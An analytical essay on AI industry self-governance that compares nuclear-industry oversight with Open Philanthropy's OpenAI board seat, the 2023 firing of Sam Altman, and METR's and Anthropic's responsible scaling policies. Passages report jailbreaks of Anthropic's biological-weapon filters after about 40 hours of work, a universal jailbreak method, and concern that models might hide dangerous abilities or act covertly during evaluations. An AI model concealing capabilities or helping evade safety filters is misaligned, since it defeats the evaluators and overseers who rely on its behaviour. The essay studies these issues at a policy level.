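INPO's inspectors had found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but management was defensive. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors. That October INPO's inspectors saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

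They had missed the worst of it. Operators were sleeping on shift, playing video games and having rubber band fights in the control room. One witness described a time when everyone in the room was asleep. Late in 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the shifts more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management without result, then went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

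King and Lenox write that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. If they mean Peach Bottom, Pate's letter does not support them, because in it Pate credits the General Electric engineers with alerting the NRC. INPO had warned the leaders of the company that ran Peach Bottom for more than two years without getting the problem fixed. The insurer was entitled to the same reports, but Pate mentions no action by the insurer in the chronology.

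INPO had more leverage once the plant was closed. It assembled a panel of industry advisers at the company's request. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan would not produce lasting change because it left senior management's approach unchanged. The NRC also rejected the company's attempt to blame the plant's staff. The company at first refused to give INPO the records of the internal investigation, then gave in. In his letter, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", pointed out that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable, and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

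The NRC let Peach Bottom restart in 1989, after the company said it had changed radically. The company also replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the closure had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

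INPO correctly identified the management failures well before the shutdown and understood them better than the company did. But the company could ignore INPO's findings until the NRC closed the plant.

### What the AI labs had by late 2026

According to King and Lenox, Rees saw that the nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry in having fewer companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case suggests that the NRC mattered most. The chemical industry also had a regulator, but nobody used it to enforce Responsible Care.

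Like the nuclear utilities, frontier labs are few in number and share a reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt the whole industry. But nuclear utilities had little reason to race each other, because a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival with a newer one. Trout describes the labs as being in an existential race for market share.

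The labs had few of INPO's mechanisms. They had the Frontier Model Forum, but no known scheme in which staff from rival labs inspected each other and reported a rating to an insurer. Outside evaluators had access only by invitation. The labs faced no real penalties for breaking their voluntary promises, and in that respect the 2023 White House accord was closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. However, the labs that scored best on keeping the accord's commitments tended to be early signers, so AI does not seem to have repeated the chemical industry's adverse selection.

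AI labs also lacked the shared liability of reactor operators, who must help pay for one another's disasters. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together, and thinks this is unlikely unless governments demand it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the proposal, but the point about governments is hard to dispute, because a lab has no obvious reason to volunteer to pay for its competitors' mistakes.

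The labs were subject to some regulation. California required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the EU required them to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. But the labs had no regulator that was tied to an inspection scheme and could be expected to shut down a lab that ignored its inspectors. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar arrangement, modeled on the supervised bodies that police American stockbrokers.

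The labs probably could not build their own equivalent of INPO before they have a regulator. New reactor companies, many of them started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, are now deciding whether to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine in a federal pilot program had entered INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and Nieh justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends on the threat of a shutdown, as it seems to have done at Peach Bottom, the NRC is taking a risk by relying on it.

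## A funder's seat on OpenAI's board

INPO could warn a utility's directors but had no vote on the board. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American funder with a program on the risks of advanced AI, gained a vote at OpenAI in 2017, when it recommended a $30 million grant and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. In 2023, a majority of the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within days.

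### The 2017 grant

OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab, and it had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, together with the board seat. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership" and that the money mattered less.

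Open Philanthropy thought AI might transform the world within 20 years. If it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy didn't claim to know what would need doing by then, and wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to find out and respond. In the meantime, Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped its involvement with a leading lab would make AI safety a more respectable field.

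None of these aims identifies a decision that OpenAI would otherwise have got wrong, so it is hard to say whether the grant succeeded. Open Philanthropy did plan to assess whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", informally each year and in more depth after three years.

The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs most worth getting close to, and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the money.

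The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, a direct competitor. Karnofsky, who was by then married to Daniela Amodei, stepped down from OpenAI's board over the potential conflict of interest. By 2023 the board included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast while he still ran Open Philanthropy. Critics said that OpenAI had sped up AI development and added to the hype, leaving less time to prepare. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, but he gave no example of a decision that changed as a result. Directors usually have to keep board business confidential, so the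 lack of examples is only weak evidence that he changed nothing.

### The dismissal

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. They could fire the chief executive without the investors' consent.

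Tasha McCauley, a tech entrepreneur, joined the board in 2018 and was "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it seemed built to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded.

On November 17, 2023, four directors fired Altman and removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave almost no details.

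Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview six months later. She said Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They also received inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* doubts that the ChatGPT episode was misconduct. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers since March 2022, and when employees bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. The essay considers the complaint about safety processes potentially serious, but notes that Toner gave no details and that no documents support it. Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection.

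OpenAI's directors had legal control of the lab, but they learned about ChatGPT, its most famous product, when the public did. Even if Altman did nothing wrong in this case, their late notice weakens the argument that a board seat gives a funder information.

The directors who dismissed Altman "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work," Toner wrote, as Xataka On reported. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full report, but its summary agrees with the directors' account on this point. Safety was still part of the background. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board had meaningful oversight of the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety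 "were going to get a lot higher".

### Staff and Microsoft

OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024). Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and the entire staff. The board could have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly everyone who worked there.

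Altman returned within days. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, explains the staff's loyalty in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. She says the employees all had a financial interest in the for-profit company, so few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his own stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

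The directors also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their authority, but had rushed the decision without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders, and had not expected it to destabilize the company. Employees who knew only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" could reasonably have questioned the board's actions, regardless of their financial stake. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

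The board might have won if it had had documents to show and a successor the staff trusted. But preparing more openly would have given Altman time to organize against it. Preparation also would not have removed the main difficulty, which was that the employees could leave together for an investor with the money to hire them all.

OpenAI's safety work also weakened after Altman returned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. It let their members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none where she could continue the work, so she left.

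### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Because OpenAI was legally a charity, it had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. After pressure from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

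Jennings cleared the deal on October 28, 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, including these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
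- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the committee, must have no seat on the company's board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds annual public reports, regular meetings with the attorney general's office, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. A San Francisco court can settle disputes, and neither side can cancel the agreement alone.

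These terms are much firmer than anything Open Philanthropy announced in 2017, but they have gaps. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. The California agreement entitles the attorney general to notice of a change of control, but not a veto. The committee has had its power over releases since September 2024, so the attorneys general preserved that power and kept it out of the company's control. The power comes close to a capability restriction, but the agreement doesn't specify any capability at which the committee must use it.

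Critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to discipline the company's chief executive, but it failed, which gives a new board little reason to try again.

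### The position in 2026

After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The foundation had become enormously rich on paper but was not very independent. Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that it had not named an executive director as of mid-2026 and that most of its directors also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who could overrule the company were therefore already directing it.

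Musk's lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted the court to reverse the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award billions of dollars in damages. David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 and 2025 deals without adequately evaluating what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion.

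On May 18, 2026, the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict left the restructuring in place while OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

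### What the seat was worth

No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy's seat led OpenAI to make any sacrifice it had not already planned. Karnofsky may have improved decisions that outsiders never heard about, and the experience may have helped his later work on Anthropic's RSP. But OpenAI already employed Amodei and Christiano, who took the risks seriously, so it would probably have done some safety research without him.

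The harm is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy's $30 million probably did little to speed up the race, since OpenAI had other donors and Microsoft's investment in 2023 was more than 300 times as large. Still, the grant was almost as much as Musk contributed, and OpenAI was free to spend it on making its models more capable. The endorsement's effect is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy told the public that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us", which may have reassured researchers who worried about AI and were deciding where to work, but nobody has measured this.

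Open Philanthropy also endorsed OpenAI at the start, when it had the least evidence to judge by, whereas EDF made McDonald's wait for its approval.

The board's safety-minded members had more formal power than EDF ever had, but they lost it once it threatened the business. The nonprofit kept its legal control of OpenAI. The company had planned to end that control and probably would have without the attorneys general, who, unlike safety organizations, have legal power over it. This is the clearest case in this account of OpenAI giving up something it wanted, and it did so because it needed the states' cooperation to complete a deal.

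It is too early to tell whether keeping that control has made OpenAI's models safer. The best test would be a case in which Kolter's committee blocked a release that the company's managers and investors wanted, and the decision stood.

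## Safety policies designed with an outside evaluator

Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave him a vote at one company. In 2023, after giving up the seat, he helped METR, then known as ARC Evals, develop a policy that any frontier lab could adopt. They called it a responsible scaling policy, after the industry's term for building more capable models. METR credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then. Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea.

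### One threshold, step by step

The policy is a list of if-then rules. A lab names a dangerous capability, then says how it will test for it, which safeguards it would need and what it will do without them. METR's main example was biological weapons:

1. The capability is giving people the expertise to build a biological weapon when they lack it, for example by walking them through laboratory procedures.
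2. The test measures how much the model helps. METR left the method open, but a lab could compare how far novices get with the model and without it.
3. The lab needs two safeguards. Users, including its own employees, must be unable to get this help from the model. Thieves must also be unable to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because whoever has the weights can strip out the restrictions.
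4. If the lab can't block the help, it must not use the model, even internally. If it can't protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with this capability until its security is good enough.

For the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought a policy might commit a lab to an indefinite pause.

People could support the same policy without agreeing about the danger. Someone who feared catastrophe would expect the tests to halt development at some point, while a skeptic would expect the models to keep passing. METR added that this would work only if the tests were accurate enough.

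If-then safety rules are hard to apply when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level of its safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it no longer felt able to argue that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects labs to stay in it for a long time.

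### Three goals and an escape clause

Karnofsky says the policies had three goals. The first, which Anthropic shared, was to make labs build safeguards on time. He expected fear of embarrassment to motivate them, because a lab that has publicly called a model unsafe without a certain protection won't want to go ahead without it. The other two were to give legislators something to copy and to get people to agree on how dangerous the models were becoming. None of these goals requires a lab to stop, and Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

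METR's post supports him only in part. METR listed being prepared to pause as one of five things a lab's policy should cover. But it also suggested an escape clause that would let a careful lab keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably risky and it had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The lab would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer safe".

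Anthropic's first exception covered only an "extreme emergency". METR's was looser but required a public admission. Karnofsky now thinks METR's exception was too optimistic. It relied on labs crossing a single clear line, early enough to prevent a disaster but late enough for governments to believe the warning.

### Into other labs and into law

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had similar policies. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with safety frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's.

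Williams and Freund write that these frameworks then served as a foundation for regulation, naming California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A code of practice details the EU act's requirements for the most capable models. Karnofsky likewise thinks that requiring some such policy is a substantial part of the most promising laws that have passed or come close to passing.

According to Karnofsky, no regulation has come close to requiring the most demanding parts of these policies, such as specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. He found that policymakers cared enormously about what labs could do without slowing down, and that it was much easier to require an existing practice than a new one. A voluntary policy is therefore a good way to get a practice into law. It also gives labs a lot of influence over what the law requires, since they decide which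 practices exist.

Once passed, the laws made part of the idea binding on the labs. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy whenever its board agrees, but its legal duties would remain, and it now has a separate compliance framework for them. Williams and Freund found that the risk reports Anthropic promises under its policy contain broadly what SB 53 and the EU code call for. If Anthropic abandoned the policy, it would still owe regulators much of the same information.

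It is uncertain how much of this legislation depended on METR. Governments have long asked dangerous industries for written safety plans, so they might have asked AI labs for them even without METR. But several labs were already using such plans, which gave governments an example to copy, and METR had said in 2023 that providing such an example was part of the plan.

### What changed inside Anthropic

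The best evidence that the policy changed a lab's conduct concerns jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without "something very much like the RSP". Anthropic's researchers built Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy pressured them to.

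Karnofsky gives more weight to the dull work that followed. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other companies that sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, had to run the same filters. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked and decide whom to exempt. Many of the people involved were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. He thinks they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal, though he is still "pretty uncertain" whether the goal deserved so much of their energy.

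Anthropic also published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This accountability is modest, but it affects everyday decisions that outsiders never see.

Karnofsky is judging his own work here. He helped invent the policy, began advising Anthropic on it about a year after its adoption, and joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on it. The most useful outside evidence comes from people who have tried to break the filters, some of whom commented on his post.

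Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, which would barely delay someone serious about building a weapon. He had relied on a published attack that got instructions for sarin, a nerve agent, but another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's safeguards then covered only biological weapons. A member of the team behind the attack confirmed this. The team had since got past the biological filters too, after something like 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the flaw after the team reported it. The UK's AI Security Institute had published a method for producing a universal jailbreak, which works on any question, but it took many months of work. Habryka acknowledged that he might have been wrong.

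These are informal reports from a comment thread, but they are more informative than Anthropic's own assurances. A well-funded weapons program could easily supply forty hours of expert work. That much work is a real obstacle for the people the ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop, who have basic technical training and would have to evade Anthropic's monitoring while they kept trying.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to work hard on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large model. But he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

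### The first revisions

Anthropic began loosening the policy well before 2026. After the first year, it admitted a few lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some tests, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six.

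Version 2.0 also weakened a threshold taken from METR's research on whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. These abilities had been METR's other main example in 2023. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that had them would automatically have triggered stronger safeguards. The revision log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that version 2.0 turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it had first set, did not justify ASL-3. It did not need METR's permission to make the change, though METR may well have agreed with it.

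In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to find a jailbreak than to steal a model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. Karnofsky recalls that some people at the company had thought the goal was to stop even these insiders, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but meeting a standard is not much of a test when the lab redefines it just as it has to comply.

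### Version 3

The next levels would have been far harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the policy implied that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it enough to have a similar effect.

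He also says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But on February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, while conceding that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that didn't include that threshold.

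The main changes in version 3.0, with later refinements, were these:

| | Before February 24, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| If the next safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause; publish the risks and explain why the benefits justify them |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
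| Threshold for automated AI research | Doing an entry-level researcher's job | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Plans for future safeguards | Fixed requirements for each level | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

The published risk assessments, called Risk Reports, are due every three to six months, and the goals make up a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

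Anthropic also retained two narrow promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

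Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite was that one careful lab can't make the world safe. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky believes that no frontier company would ever slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and that some of Anthropic's rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a lab that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded in the current political climate.

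He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He says a runner will get a faster time by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record. The jailbreak filters were an achievable goal, while protection from state-backed hackers was closer to an unachievable one.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind, though they had doubted it would ever pause. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, which they thought was the best option.

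They still had serious complaints. Anthropic would be judging its own work, because the policy requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has cut important information from the public report. They said Anthropic could fairly easily have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before each release of a highly capable model. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby for it harder than it does. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

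### A promise that sounded firmer than it was

Habryka was angrier about how Anthropic's employees had described the old policy. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, though the company had always been able to revise the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep a promise that made no sense, but he thought it should still answer for making promises it was inevitably going to break.

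Habryka had told Anthropic's staff for years that they could not keep model weights safe from state-backed hackers, and he says that they dismissed him as lacking expertise. Their confidence may have misled others. Some people told him that America had to beat China to advanced AI, and when he objected that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. Another commenter, who had discussed AI security with funders and policy groups, had never heard any of them cite Anthropic's policy as a reason for their plans. The harm is therefore hard to estimate, but an outside group that helps a lab make an unrealistic promise bears some responsibility for the people who believe it.

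One reply came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier insisted that the policy stated very clearly when the company would pause. He said he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation. He now considered that "extremely unlikely", so he thought people should expect less from the policies, and he said version 3 relied on transparency instead. The laws in California and New York, whatever they have achieved, are therefore not the kind of regulation he had hoped for.

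### Amendments since February

Some later changes to version 3 gave more power to people outside Anthropic's management. Since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Since July 8, Anthropic has had to disclose, in general terms, where it has removed something from the public version.

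Employees' access to the complete report narrowed slightly. Version 3.0 had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises it to at least 200 people and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. The July revision also made the research threshold harder to cross. The threshold doesn't count as met if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

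The new documents have some substance. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on the risk from misaligned models alone, and lists among its limitations that the models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes. Anthropic has also met one of its harder Roadmap goals almost three months early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the results with those of hundreds of participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Missing the goal would only have embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, so its effort supports Karnofsky's view that a lab will sometimes work hard without the threat of a pause. However, Anthropic itself chose the goal and decided that it had been met.

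Williams and Freund feared that other labs would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra in return. It is unclear whether any has done so. Karnofsky wants other labs to copy version 3. He expects that a lab with little interest in safety would drop a promise to pause as soon as it mattered, so he sees little to lose if such labs admit that now.

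### Did it displace legislation?

People have worried almost from the start that these policies would distract from lawmaking. METR edited its post in October 2023 after readers objected that it seemed to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation. The edited version says that voluntary commitments will not be enough.

Habryka thinks conditional commitments still did harm by drawing effort away from immediate regulation. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he argued that around 2023 people worried about AI could have told policymakers that progress was already too fast and asked for measures such as limits on the computing power labs use for training. Instead, he guessed, around 60% of the community's talent and funding moved to plans in which evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would supply the conditions for action, and people inside labs and governments would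 supply the responses. He thinks this approach has failed because the tests don't give clear answers and the few companies that made such commitments regretted it. He urged people to work on rules that would take effect immediately, such as liability for harm caused by AI and moratoriums on new data centers.

Political support for slowing AI had been much weaker than Karnofsky had hoped, but he thought this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He said that evaluations had attracted people and money before anyone proposed conditional commitments, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have deprived researchers of many chances to learn about safety while preventing almost no risk.

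Habryka answered that he was comparing the RSP effort with regulation that would have slowed the labs gradually, not defending a pause in 2023. Karnofsky replied that SB 53 and the EU code both contain significant elements of the RSP approach, while explicit attempts to slow AI have made no progress.

Karnofsky is right about the results, but they don't settle the argument. If most of the effort went into evaluation-based policies, one would expect those to become law even if the alternatives would have done as well with the same support. Habryka's evidence has a similar weakness. One of his examples of direct regulation was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024, which might show that the political support was never there or that the bill needed more people working on it.

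Both sides also revised their numerical claims when challenged. Habryka had suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the policy, but lowered his estimate to 15–20% of the company's work after Karnofsky objected. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that only two or three of METR's staff had worked in AI safety before joining. After another commenter listed more than a dozen with earlier ties to the field, Barnes conceded that she had overstated this and said she meant full-time technical jobs.

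Drafting lab policies probably took some time away from drafting bills. But most of METR's jobs are technical, and it isn't obvious that many of the people who took them would otherwise have lobbied legislators. The greater loss may have been in what the safety community asked for. Habryka's central complaint is that for two years its policy experts talked to officials about tests and company frameworks when they could have been arguing that AI might kill everyone.

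### How much METR changed

Anthropic accepted burdens from the filters that most companies would avoid, including annoyed customers and a great deal of staff time. Karnofsky thinks it would otherwise have done less, which is plausible because the work involved so many departments that it could easily have stalled.

Anthropic may not have needed METR for this. Its founders were worried about AI and might have written a similar policy themselves. The designers weren't typical outsiders either, since Karnofsky and Christiano had close ties to the founders. The other labs had fewer such ties, but they adopted their policies while governments were pressing them. Britain's technology secretary was already talking publicly about responsible scaling, and the UK was about to host an international summit on AI safety. Some kind of safety framework would likely have appeared without METR, but METR probably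 made the policies more specific and got them adopted sooner.

Anthropic kept the promises it could meet while still competing, including the filters and the reports. It gave up or narrowed its promises to pause, to stop state-backed thieves and to guard against its own most skilled employees before any of these promises forced it to hold back a model. The filters have probably made it harder for an amateur to get help with a biological weapon. The policy has done much less about the danger that most concerned METR, which is that labs will lose control of their models.

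Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. There is evidence that the company did not co-opt him, despite the timing. METR's escape clause dates from 2023, and he later suggested similar clauses in his own writing on conditional commitments. Habryka, who called his experience of dealing with Anthropic on the subject "pretty universally terrible", made an exception for Karnofsky and said that his position had been consistent. Still, the safety organizations lost one of the policy's designers to the company it was supposed to restrain. METR stayed outside the company and now reviews the Risk Reports that replaced the promise to pause.

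## METR's reviews inside the frontier labs

METR tested models for the labs before any lab had a responsible scaling policy. In March 2023, while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The testers concluded that neither model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. By September 2026, METR listed 12 evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and three evaluations of Chinese models whose developers took no part.

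A model's scores show what it did on the tester's tasks, but not whether it was holding back or whether its training made the results misleading. Often only the lab can find that out. So when METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that had to be true for the results to mean much. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made the evaluators more confident in their findings. In the version it gave Anthropic that summer, METR asked the company to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.

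A reviewer with this much access might change what a lab writes, how it guards its models, or whether it trains or releases one. Changing what the lab writes is by far the easiest, but a more accurate report doesn't necessarily make the model less dangerous.

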